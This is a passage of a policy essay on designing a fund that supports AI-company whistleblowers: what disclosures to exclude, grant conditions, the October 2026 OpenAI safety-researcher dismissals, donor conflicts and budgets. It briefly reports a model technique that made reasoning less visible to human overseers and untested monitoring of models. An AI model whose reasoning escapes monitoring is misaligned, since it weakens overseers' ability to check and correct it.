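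## Setting conditions that discourage reckless disclosure

A worker who refuses a non-disparagement agreement remains free to criticise the company but, like Kokotajlo, must usually still keep its information confidential. A fund can therefore pay someone for refusing a gag agreement without paying them for disclosing secrets.

Suppose a researcher resigns because the company tested a new model for only four days. The researcher can write that the company's published safety plan is dangerous because it sets no minimum testing time. This is an opinion about public facts. Writing that the new model was tested for only four days would reveal confidential information but would hardly endanger anyone. Posting the test questions with the model's answers could give readers instructions for a weapon.

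Confidentiality agreements often forbid harmless disclosures as strictly as dangerous ones. The signers of the June 2024 "right to warn" letter complained that such agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. A fund that adopted the company's definition of "confidential" would reject nearly everyone who had said anything specific, so it needs its own list of disclosures it will not support.

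### Information that can do harm

The list of information that a fund should never pay anyone to publish can be short. The table gives four kinds, and what a worker can usually report instead.

| Information | Harm from releasing it | What the worker can report |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Strangers can run the model without its safeguards | Which protections against theft are missing |
| Unfixed security flaws | Attackers can use them | That a serious flaw exists, and how long the company has known |
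| Dangerous biological details | They could help someone make or spread a pathogen | That the model gave such help, without its answers |
| Personal data | Users or colleagues could face harassment or fraud | How many people the problem affects, without names |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Once weights are online, nobody can recall the copies, so a good motive does not make releasing them acceptable.

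Security flaws are dangerous mainly before the company fixes them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details. A fund could set a similar waiting period. Workers can also draw attention to a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, warned that the company's image generator produced harmful pictures from innocent requests. AIWI credits him with prompting official attention and, eventually, better filters.

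Personal data is the easiest material to remove from a disclosure. Haugen's lawyers gave Congress redacted copies of her Facebook documents, and the press worked from those copies. A fund could pay for redaction, which takes hours of a lawyer's time that few workers can afford.

Details of a model's design are harder to classify. On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model, used a technique that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans. Eight days later Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter whether changes such as "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would weaken oversight of its AI agents. A competitor could profit from knowing how the technique works, but the public has a strong interest in knowing that it makes a model harder to monitor. A fund could support workers who disclose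 such an effect publicly but describe the method only to officials.

### Possible conditions and what they cost

A new fund could start from the disclaimer on AIWI's defence grants page, which limits the three listed programmes to "good faith whistleblowing in the public interest based on legally-obtained information". The programmes will not support illegal activity or the disclosure of information obtained by hacking or social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

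These terms exclude workers who stole information but not those who disclose it carelessly. An engineer who learned of an unfixed flaw through ordinary work obtained the information legally and could still post it online. A fund therefore has to consider what workers did with information as well as how they got it.

A fund that requires information to be "legally obtained" needs to define the phrase, because a company can call almost any copied file stolen. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court restored a jury's verdict for a personnel executive who had copied more than 1,800 pages of company documents and given them to her lawyers for her discrimination case. The court told judges to weigh how an employee got a document, whom they showed it to and why they hadn't waited for the court to order its release. A fund could exclude anyone who committed a crime to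 get information, and treat a breach of company policy as one factor to weigh.

The fund could require workers to take legal advice before they disclose anything, which would be cheap. Two hours with a lawyer at $800 an hour cost $1,600, and AIWI notes that the lawyer can bring in technical experts whose advice is also privileged. The fund should not require workers to follow the advice, since cautious lawyers will often recommend silence. Requiring legal advice mainly hurts people who spoke before they had heard of the fund, but they could still qualify by showing that they took sensible precautions themselves.

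A worker should also have reasonable grounds for a factual claim, even if the claim turns out to be wrong. Suppose an engineer finds an empty results folder and tells a regulator that the company skipped a safety test, but the results were stored elsewhere. The engineer acted reasonably if they first asked two colleagues where the results were, but recklessly if they asked no one when a single question would have settled it. In a laboratory game, protecting anyone who claimed to believe their report increased false reports, so the fund should ask what the worker had seen. Assessing that evidence requires a reviewer who understands the technology. The condition should not apply to opinions, because the fund would then have to decide which critics are right about AI.

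Choosing a suitable recipient for a disclosure limits harm more than any other precaution. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduced the "right to warn" letter in full. The letter's signers accepted that workers should first use an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, if the company had an adequate one. If it didn't have one, they wanted to stay free to tell the public.

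A fund could require workers to follow that order for secrets but set no such limit on opinions or public facts. This would disadvantage workers whose official channel is slow or staffed by people who lack the skill to understand the report. The fund could let these workers go beyond that channel after a set time, say 60 days without a meaningful answer, but still not let them publish anything in the table.

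The fund should never pay by the document or the headline. At $5,000 a document, an employee with 20 relevant files could earn $100,000 by copying all of them, even though one might be enough. Paying this way would also make it harder for the fund to deny that it had induced a breach of contract. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, partly because he had played no part in recording it. A fund that paid for each document could hardly make that argument. Under this rule, donors would lose a convenient measure of results but little else.

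The payment also must not depend on what the recipient says, even if that means donors pay someone who defends the company. The fund can still refuse to support the publication of model weights or personal data, because that rule applies equally to the company's critics and defenders.

Most of these conditions are unnecessary for someone who has only refused to sign a gag agreement. That person has disclosed nothing, so requiring legal advice, a suitable recipient and a well-founded claim before compensating them for lost equity would delay the grant without preventing any harm. The fund should apply those checks only to people who ask it to cover the consequences of a disclosure.

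### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how little a fund may know when someone needs its help. On 1 October the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Wang was a programme manager. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had taken part in OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

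The inquiry that led to their dismissal reportedly began with The Information's article about Astra, which OpenAI treated as a possible leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of what followed. In September OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Some of the chats used disappearing messages, which delete themselves after a set time.

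OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish its specific reasons for the firings. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns and described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three researchers had disclosed. The company also praised their willingness to challenge ideas.

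The researchers answered on 8 October with a four-page letter, denying that they had leaked concerns about Astra to The Information or done anything improper in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The table lists the researchers' more specific accounts and the evidence that could test them.

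| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | His instructions and the messages |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting, and IT did not act on her request to remove it | The dated request and the access records |
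| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing materials | The shared copies, and any approval for the work |

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements. Disappearing messages fit OpenAI's suspicion, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and they may also have destroyed evidence that would have cleared the researchers. Balesni's editing, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) described based on the letter, shows some care. It also shows that he shared materials, so the dispute may be over whether what remained in them was confidential.

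Wang's case concerns access, so the relevant condition is that information be lawfully obtained. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to open a computer file do not break the federal hacking law by opening it for a forbidden purpose. If Wang's account is right, she has a good defense to any charge under that law, though she may still have broken company policy. California's computer-crime law is broader, and a lawyer would have to check it separately.

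The choice of recipient is another difficulty. Soon after the dismissals, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private AI safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He added that the lack of legal protection did not make the dismissals right, and withheld judgement until more facts were known. Nolan (2026) quoted him in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* and agreed that the researchers probably wouldn't legally count as whistleblowers.

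His view gives a fund good reason to be wary of secrets going to private groups, which may have friends or funders at competing companies. But OpenAI itself let in METR and Redwood Research for six days after the Hugging Face incident, according to Nolan. The company might permit one conversation between an employee and these outside researchers but not another. A fund should therefore ask what the employer had authorised and whether the recipient had agreed to keep the information confidential.

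On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

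The letter gave a possible motive for retaliation. Citing the *New York Times*, it said two OpenAI employees had warned, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This account makes the researchers' concerns about monitoring more credible, but it doesn't show what they sent to anyone.

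The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI had fired the three researchers for sharing information with an outside safety group, but the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Both could be true if the information was not confidential. Casar had also called the dismissals "outrageous" in the first days, before the researchers gave their account. A fund should treat the letter as good questions from politicians who had already taken a side.

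### What a fund could decide at once

If the three had applied to a fund in the first week of October, it could safely have paid for independent lawyers knowing only that an AI company had dismissed them and accused them of mishandling information. A lawyer could help even someone who had broken the rules, for instance by telling them to stop deleting messages and return any company files. The fund could also have offered a few months of living costs to anyone who needed them.

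The fund could have rejected some requests just as quickly. No public account describes anyone refusing to sign a gag agreement, so the fund had no basis for a grant that compensates such a refusal. If OpenAI had offered severance pay in exchange for silence, the exit papers would have shown it. Promising to cover damages for future disclosures would also have been unwise while nobody outside the dispute knew what the past disclosures contained.

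The fund would have had to wait for the facts in the table before compensating anyone for lost equity or a damaged career, or giving an award for courage. It would also have to judge the three separately, because a joint letter doesn't make them responsible for each other's conduct. Wang could have misused an email account even if Korbak had done nothing except his job.

A fund could more easily divide Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal into questions it can answer. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to his fuller account, which Zvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*, he had earlier written a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity and refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign. Zvi warned that this was only one side of the story, though OpenAI had not responded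 to it after more than a week.

A fund could have asked a technical expert, working under Aschenbrenner's lawyer, to read the document and report whether it contained anything dangerous. This would have answered the fund's main concern within days, though it would not have shown why OpenAI fired him. An expert could not do the same for a chat whose messages had been automatically deleted.

Aschenbrenner also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had offered him equity worth close to $1 million, although he was just short of his vesting date, and that he turned it down because he did not want to sign the exit papers. A fund that covers refused severance could have considered this loss under its usual cap using only the offer and the unsigned papers, without deciding whether he had leaked anything.

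### Carelessness and wrongful exclusion

The moral hazard is that workers may become careless about what they reveal. This risk is greatest when an indemnity pool promises in advance to cover damages from a disclosure. It is much smaller when a fund pays for advice, since the advice itself makes carelessness less likely. No fund can remove all of a worker's own risk, because stealing trade secrets is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

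The harm done by strict conditions is harder to see, because the people they exclude seldom make the news. Any company can accuse a departing critic of mishandling information, so a fund that rejected everyone accused would in effect let companies decide whom it could help. An accused worker may also be unable to prove their innocence because the proof is on a laptop that security staff took away.

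In a hypothetical case, 100 people ask a fund for help after a disclosure, of whom 90 were careful and 10 were reckless. A lenient fund turns away 4 of the reckless applicants and 5 of the careful ones. A strict fund that demands documentary proof on every point turns away 8 reckless applicants and 30 careful ones. The stricter rules therefore exclude 4 more reckless people and 25 more careful ones. They are worthwhile only if paying one reckless person does more harm than turning away about six careful ones.

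A fund should require more evidence from applicants when the information they may have disclosed is more dangerous. Leaking model weights or instructions for making a pathogen could plausibly do serious harm, so the fund should be strict in those cases even with sympathetic applicants. An indiscreet remark about a product's launch date is much less likely to do such harm. If an applicant may have released information listed in the table of harmful information, the fund could provide only a lawyer until the applicant has explained what happened. In other cases, it could accept a plausible account with some supporting evidence and check the details later.

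### Provisional grants, repayment and appeals

A provisional grant lets the fund help before it knows who is right. It might pay $30,000 within two weeks, enough for 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $800 an hour and $14,000 towards living costs. Grants to all three OpenAI researchers would have cost $90,000. The fund would decide on any larger grant once it had the main documents, or after six months if the company still refused to release them.

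The application should record only the dates, the kind of information and the kind of recipient. A company that sues the worker may demand the fund's files, and a detailed confession or a copied secret in them would then cause further harm. The fund should also keep its decision private unless the worker agrees to publish it, since an employer could present a rejection as proof of guilt.

The fund should require repayment only with proof of bad faith, such as a lie about a material fact in the application or a court's finding that the worker stole information to sell it. A settlement or an accusation by the employer is not enough, and neither is losing a lawsuit, because honest people sometimes lose. The fund shouldn't try to recover money that a lawyer has already earned.

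The power to demand repayment will recover very little money. If a fund made 100 provisional grants of $30,000 and 5 per cent went to people acting in bad faith, it would lose $150,000 out of $3 million. Suing one of them could easily cost more than the grant. The threat of repayment may also frighten honest workers who know how readily a company can allege misconduct. The power's main use is to let the fund stop further payments. The agreement for a replacement grant paid in instalments could also let the fund stop paying if a court finds that the recipient unlawfully released information in one of the four forbidden categories. Criticism of the company, the donors or the fund should never be a ground for stopping payments.

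The funds that AIWI lists have discretion over whom they support, which lets them move fast but leaves a rejected applicant with little to do except try another fund. A fairer arrangement would give applicants a short written reason and two weeks to request a review by someone who had no part in the decision. If a fund wanted to end a provisional grant early, it could keep paying living costs during the review so that the worker would not have to drop the appeal to pay the rent.

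Some appeals will depend on facts that emerge much later. An access record might show that a researcher opened an executive's email after the recruiting work had ended, or a dated request might confirm that the researcher had asked to have the access removed. The fund should reopen decisions for or against a worker when important new evidence appears, with no deadline for a worker who could not have obtained it sooner. Reopening a case against a worker should still require the same proof of bad faith.

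## Financing and governing a fund, and comparing it with other uses of the money

Carefully written conditions won't protect workers if donors can influence how the fund applies them. Most people rich enough to compensate workers for lost AI equity also have some stake in the AI industry, so before taking its first case, a fund should decide whose money it will refuse.

### Who could pay

An AI company's competitors could easily afford to support its critics, but their money would damage a fund more than any other. Competition is a poor legal defence for inducing a breach of contract, and a link to a competitor makes critics easy to dismiss. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, who controls a competing AI developer.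 In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the subpoenas aimed to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. A fund that had taken Musk's money would have confirmed OpenAI's suspicion. One subpoena went to the Midas Project, a small watchdog group whose founder, Tyler Johnston, said it had never taken money from Musk.

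Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have been able to bet against Anthropic since it went public in November 2026. AIWI credits Frances Haugen's disclosures with a 5 per cent fall in Facebook's share price. An investor who shorted a million Anthropic shares at their 23 November closing price of $87.64 would gain about $4.4 million from a fall of that size, almost enough to finance a $5 million fund. Short sellers want facts that stand up to checking, but they also want them published when it suits their bet. The fund's case files might also contain unpublished information about a listed company, and trading on that can be a crime. A fund should refuse money from anyone betting against a company whose staff it covers, and bar its own staff from trading in those companies' shares.

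AI workers could finance a fund themselves, as union members finance a strike fund. If 2,000 of them paid $50 a month, they would raise $1.2 million a year and need just over four years to reach $5 million. Their money would be the hardest for a company to discredit, but an employer that obtained the list of contributors could retaliate against them.

Small donors have few conflicts of interest, but most can't give much. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, also runs a pooled fund open to anyone. In 2025, 2,171 donors gave that fund $1.5 million, or about $690 each, according to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. At that average, a $5 million fund would need more than 7,200 donors. The pooled fund's donations for the whole year would not have covered the $2 million that Kokotajlo stood to lose.

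That leaves wealthy individuals and foundations. One investor can be enough to start a legal fund. *New legal aid fund for sleuths* (Else, 2024) reported an investor's pledge of $1 million to help science whistleblowers.

### What foundations have given so far

The table lists grants to organisations that help AI whistleblowers. The amounts come from the funders' pages, except the amount for Psst, which Psst reported itself.

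| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $150,000 | General support, including a $50,000 matching pledge |
| AIWI, under its former name OAISIS | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $251,000 | General support |
| Psst | Silicon Valley Community Fund | $400,000 | Start-up funding |
| The Signals Network | MacArthur Foundation, 2026 | $600,000 | General operations, over three years |

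The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* made $50,000 of LASST's $150,000 grant conditional on LASST raising the same amount elsewhere by the end of March 2026. The remaining $100,000 would pay for only half of one expensive legal case, and LASST could spend it on any of its work. Matching pledges are meant to make recipients less dependent on one donor. That aim is sensible here because all the money in that grant round came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

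Psst's *Re-inventing whistleblowing as collective action* lists a $400,000 grant and $16,000 from individuals, so one funder supplied 96 per cent of Psst's early money. The Signals Network's funding is less concentrated. Its MacArthur Foundation grant, described in the foundation's *The Signals Network*, averages $200,000 a year, or 23 per cent of the $856,000 in revenue that the charity budgeted for the year to June 2026.

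Even an established charity has little to spend on each whistleblower. The Signals Network's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) reports 556 requests for help in 2025, up 268 per cent from 2024, and 79 people supported. The charity budgeted $105,000 for its whistleblower protection programme, or about $1,300 for each of those 79 people, though they also received help from salaried staff. The programme's fund came under such pressure that the charity had to appeal for more money. A single $2 million replacement grant would equal about 19 years of the programme's budget.

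### When AI equity pays for criticism of AI companies

The largest new source of money for AI safety is equity in AI companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given away $7 billion, most of it from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient now also advises other donors, who gave more than $200 million through it in 2025.

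Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, called Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told him that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could produce about $40 billion a year in donations. Berger also said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." The personal ties are close, however. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient.)

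A gift from an Anthropic employee creates a conflict of interest in nearly every case the fund is likely to see. The donor's remaining shares may lose value when a worker leaving Anthropic speaks, while a worker leaving OpenAI would be taking money from a competitor's staff. A similar problem could have arisen when OpenAI dismissed researchers in October 2026. OpenAI suspected them of passing secrets to someone at Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient the year before. If Coefficient had also paid for the researchers' lawyers, OpenAI could have pointed out that the same funder supported both the suspected leakers and the alleged recipient's employer.

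It is less clear that such donors would protect Anthropic. Transformer quotes a forum user who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". It also reports that Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US, a disappointed applicant, accused Coefficient of denying her group funds to serve Anthropic's interests. Many Anthropic employees give to safety groups because they fear what AI may do, and those who donate shares have less to lose when the price falls. Still, a worker deciding whether to criticise Anthropic can't know donors' motives, and may reasonably avoid a fund that depends on them.

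Anthropic's matching scheme makes the conflict larger. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge to charity, and one for each share that newer employees pledge. About half the staff take part. If a longer-serving employee pledged $100,000 and both the pledge and the match went to a fund, it would receive $400,000, including $300,000 from Anthropic. Canelakes cites an estimate of $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matches, so the company would supply about 70 per cent of the total. A fund that bans corporate donations needs to specify whether the ban covers matches.

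Other organisations have different rules about whose money they accept. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's effects on society, takes no corporate money. Transformer reports that METR refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions, while Epoch AI, a research group, accepts money from large AI companies. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also refuses personal donations from employees of companies developing the most advanced AI. Tarbell's rule is the safest model for a fund, but it would stop workers from supporting one another. An exception for gifts of up to $1,000 a year that employers don't match would let them contribute without giving anyone much influence.

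A fund could still accept a grant from Coefficient if the money came from sources unconnected to AI companies, though this is hard to verify when a grantmaker has many donors. Limiting every donor to a quarter of the fund's income after its first two years would help more, because the fund could then lose any one donor without closing.

### Equity that rises and falls

Pledged shares are an unreliable way to pay lawyers. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and would be worth $136 billion at the offer price of $83. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders have promised 80 per cent of their equity, but the company describes those pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

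Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. The forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* similarly argues that Coefficient and the charity evaluator GiveWell now both depend on the same volatile source. A fund for departing workers would be especially exposed, because a crash in AI shares could cut its income just as companies laid off staff and asked them to sign exit agreements. The fund should count a pledge as income only when the cash arrives.

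Donated shares help a fund that has promised to repay units at a later price, just as purchased shares would. Suppose a fund promises five former Anthropic employees the future value of 10,000 shares each. The table compares a fund that starts with $5 million in cash with one that starts with 50,000 shares.

| Share price | The fund owes | Fund holding cash has | Fund holding shares has |
|---|---|---|---|
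| $50 | $2.5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| $100 | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $200 | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million |

The offset works only for claims against the same company. A fund that values losses on the day a worker leaves, or caps its grants, barely needs it and should sell donated shares as soon as it can. A fund that does need the shares should have an outside trustee hold them and sell them under rules set in advance, so that the people choosing cases have no reason to worry about the share price.

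### Keeping donors out of cases

Donors can set the fund's purpose and total budget, but a separate panel should decide who gets help. A panel of five might include two employment lawyers, a security specialist, a former AI worker and someone from a press-freedom charity. None of them should own AI company equity or work for a donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is only a partial model, because it had twelve outside evaluators but let Tallinn make the final adjustments. Letting a donor adjust the results is reasonable when the donor is choosing charities, but it would be dangerous when the applicant might be about to criticise a company the donor has invested in.

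Donors should never see applications or learn recipients' names, and they should not be able to reserve a gift for critics of one company. The fund also needs to be able to refuse or return gifts. The Signals Network, in its *Donors and Financials*, reserves the right to do so with any donation that might undermine its independence, credibility or reputation. A fund can return a gift only if it hasn't already spent the money on something it can't stop, which is another reason to limit each donor's share.

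Publishing donations lets workers judge a fund's conflicts of interest. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. A fund for AI workers could use a lower threshold, such as $5,000. It has to be more careful when publishing its spending, because even anonymous figures can identify recipients. The Signals Network kept 78 of its 79 cases in 2025 anonymous, but if a small fund reported one $400,000 grant in a year when one prominent researcher left OpenAI, people would guess who received it. The fund could publish the number of requests every year, and combine several years of grants until each category has at least five recipients.

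Subpoenas are a serious threat to confidentiality. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that OpenAI asked the Midas Project for all its funding sources, including when each donor gave and how much. Johnston has said the company also asked which former employees the group had spoken to and what it had told them. The same demand to a compensation fund would expose the people it was set up to protect.

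In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court let a civil rights group keep its membership list from the state because its members faced reprisals. Courts weigh this protection against the other side's need for evidence, so a fund can't promise complete secrecy. It can keep legal advice with the worker's lawyer, identify cases by number and delete old records on a fixed schedule. Once a lawsuit seems likely, it has to stop deleting, because destroying evidence could be a crime.

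A subpoena can also make it harder to buy insurance. Johnston said that insurers refused to insure the Midas Project because of news coverage of the dispute, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. A new fund should buy liability insurance before its first controversial case and keep enough cash to defend itself if the insurer later cancels the policy.

### A $5 million budget

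The table shows how a fund might spend $5 million over three years. The numbers of workers are assumptions.

| Purpose | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, insurance and office | $300,000 a year | $900,000 |
| Advice before signing | 150 workers, five hours each at $800 an hour | $600,000 |
| Legal cases | 10 cases averaging $100,000 | $1 million |
| Living costs | 10 workers, $8,000 a month for five months | $400,000 |
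| Replacement grants | 3 grants of up to $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| Reserve for subpoenas and lawsuits against the fund | | $500,000 |
| Reserve for closing | Six months of running costs, plus $250,000 for open cases | $400,000 |

Running costs of $300,000 a year are realistic only if an existing charity provides the office and accounts. The Signals Network budgeted $633,000 for everything except its protection programme. Having a charity host the fund would also keep the money under separate control, which helped the TIME'S UP Legal Defense Fund survive.

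The fund should close by a fixed rule, because staff will always find another deserving applicant. It should stop accepting cases once its uncommitted money falls to $900,000, the total of the two reserves. It should then finish its existing cases and give any remaining money to a charity named in its founding documents. The fund should pay workers to whom it has promised money before anyone else, and it should announce the closure immediately so that nobody refuses a gag agreement believing the fund is still open.

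One $2 million replacement grant costs as much as 10 legal cases at $200,000 each, or 100 at $20,000. It would use up all the money in this budget for advice, legal cases and living costs. Paying for a lawyer is usually a better use of the money, even for a worker with $2 million at stake. A $200,000 case over a claim of that size recovers more than it costs, on average, if the chance of winning is above 10 per cent. That chance was 29 per cent even under the strictest contract in the San Francisco example.

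The single grant could be worth more than the legal cases if it persuades an influential person to refuse. Suppose the fund promises a senior researcher $2 million, which raises the chance of refusal by 50 percentage points, or half an additional refusal on average. Spending the same money on ten legal cases might produce three additional refusals, if three of those workers would have signed without a lawyer, so the grant produces 2.5 fewer. But the researcher's refusal might also lead the company to release 500 former staff from their gag agreements, roughly the number who may have signed at OpenAI. The grant would make up the difference if it made that release half a percentage point more likely than the ten cases would. At a company where only 50 people had signed, the increase would have to be five percentage points.

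A fund's promise of compensation increases the pressure on a company only if it changes a researcher's decision. Kokotajlo had no such promise when he refused OpenAI's gag agreement, so paying him $2 million afterwards would not have increased the pressure on OpenAI.

### A test case

Donors could instead spend the money on changing the terms for everyone. The table shows which approaches need a worker to refuse first.

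| Use of the money | Must someone refuse first? | Who could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Test case against the forfeiture clause | Usually | Workers with similar contracts, if a court publishes a ruling |
| Publicity | No, but somebody has to reveal the terms | Everyone at that company, if it gives way |
| Contract reform | No | Staff whose contracts the company changes |
| Law reform | No | Everyone the law covers |

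One commenter on simeon_c's proposal preferred a lawsuit to repayment and expected OpenAI's forfeiture clause to fail in court. The precedent would help other former staff only if the case reached a public ruling, and OpenAI could avoid one by offering to return the equity. Suppose the chance is 50 per cent that no arbitration clause applies, 40 per cent that the parties don't settle, and 87 per cent that the plaintiff wins. The chance of a useful precedent is then about 17 per cent (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.87). OpenAI's reversal in 2024 would have ended such a case within weeks.

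A challenge to the forfeiture usually needs a worker who has refused to sign, because courts seldom rule on losses that may never happen. A challenge to the gag itself may not need one, because people who have already signed could sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which covers breaches of the state's labour law that affect their colleagues too. In *Doe v. Google* (2020), a state appeals court let workers use the Act to challenge Google's confidentiality rules, and Google later settled for $27 million.

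Donors need not pay the whole cost of a lawsuit. *Litigate-for-Impact*, an appeal for a lawsuit against an AI company, describes a lawyer who would be paid from any damages, while donors would cover the plaintiff's other expenses. Its organiser promised to return unspent money or give it to a group that supports insiders. Paying the lawyer from damages suits a claim for valuable equity, but a lawsuit that seeks only to void a gag agreement would produce no damages to pay the lawyer from.

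### Publicity

Publicity has the best record so far, since OpenAI backed down within a week of the first Vox report. AIWI says Kokotajlo's disclosure, the "right to warn" letter and the SEC complaint led both OpenAI and Anthropic to drop their terms. But OpenAI had released its former staff from the terms before the letter or the complaint appeared, so Kokotajlo's refusal and the leaked documents explain its decision much better.

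Funding reporting is cheap compared with replacing lost equity. If an investigative journalist costs $150,000 a year, $2 million pays for about 13 years of work. Tallinn's 2025 grant round included $783,000 for the Tarbell Center, more than five times what LASST received, though Tarbell's journalists cover far more than gag agreements. But donors can't tell an independent newsroom what to investigate, and a reporter may find nothing.

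Embarrassing one company may also not change what the others do. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) found that OpenAI was the only leading AI developer that had published its whistleblowing policy, and it had done so after its gag agreements were revealed. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published theirs.

Someone who has signed a gag agreement can still publicize it by leaking the papers, but this is a large risk if the agreement is secret. A worker who has refused to sign can describe the demand more safely, unless an earlier confidentiality agreement forbids it. A fund that pays for advice for workers before they sign can therefore help reporters without paying for a story.

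### Contract and law reform

The cheapest reform is a sentence in the equity grant stating that the release a departing worker must sign will not include a non-disparagement clause. A second sentence could guarantee former staff equal access to tender offers. Drafting model language would take a lawyer 25 hours and cost $20,000. Researchers with several job offers could ask for these terms before joining, when they have the most bargaining power. Contract terms are also safer than a public assurance, because the worker can enforce them. But they help only at companies that agree to them, and the companies most determined to silence critics are the least likely to agree.

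A law could bind all AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI judged that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act met almost all of the institute's criteria for a good whistleblower law. But the bill wouldn't protect someone who criticises a company in the press, so donors who care most about gag agreements would have to campaign for a broader ban on non-disparagement terms.

Tax law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying. A charity that elects the standard spending test and spends $5 million evenly over three years may put about $233,000 a year into lobbying. Anthropic alone gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, as Canelakes notes. A small fund would have more influence by giving legislators evidence, such as exit papers with the names removed, than by paying for lobbying. Workers who have refused to sign are well placed to supply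 it.

These campaigns can take years, while OpenAI gave some departing staff a week to decide. A fund that supports reform should therefore keep its money for advice and replacement grants separate from its campaign money, so that it can still help someone who has to decide before the terms change.
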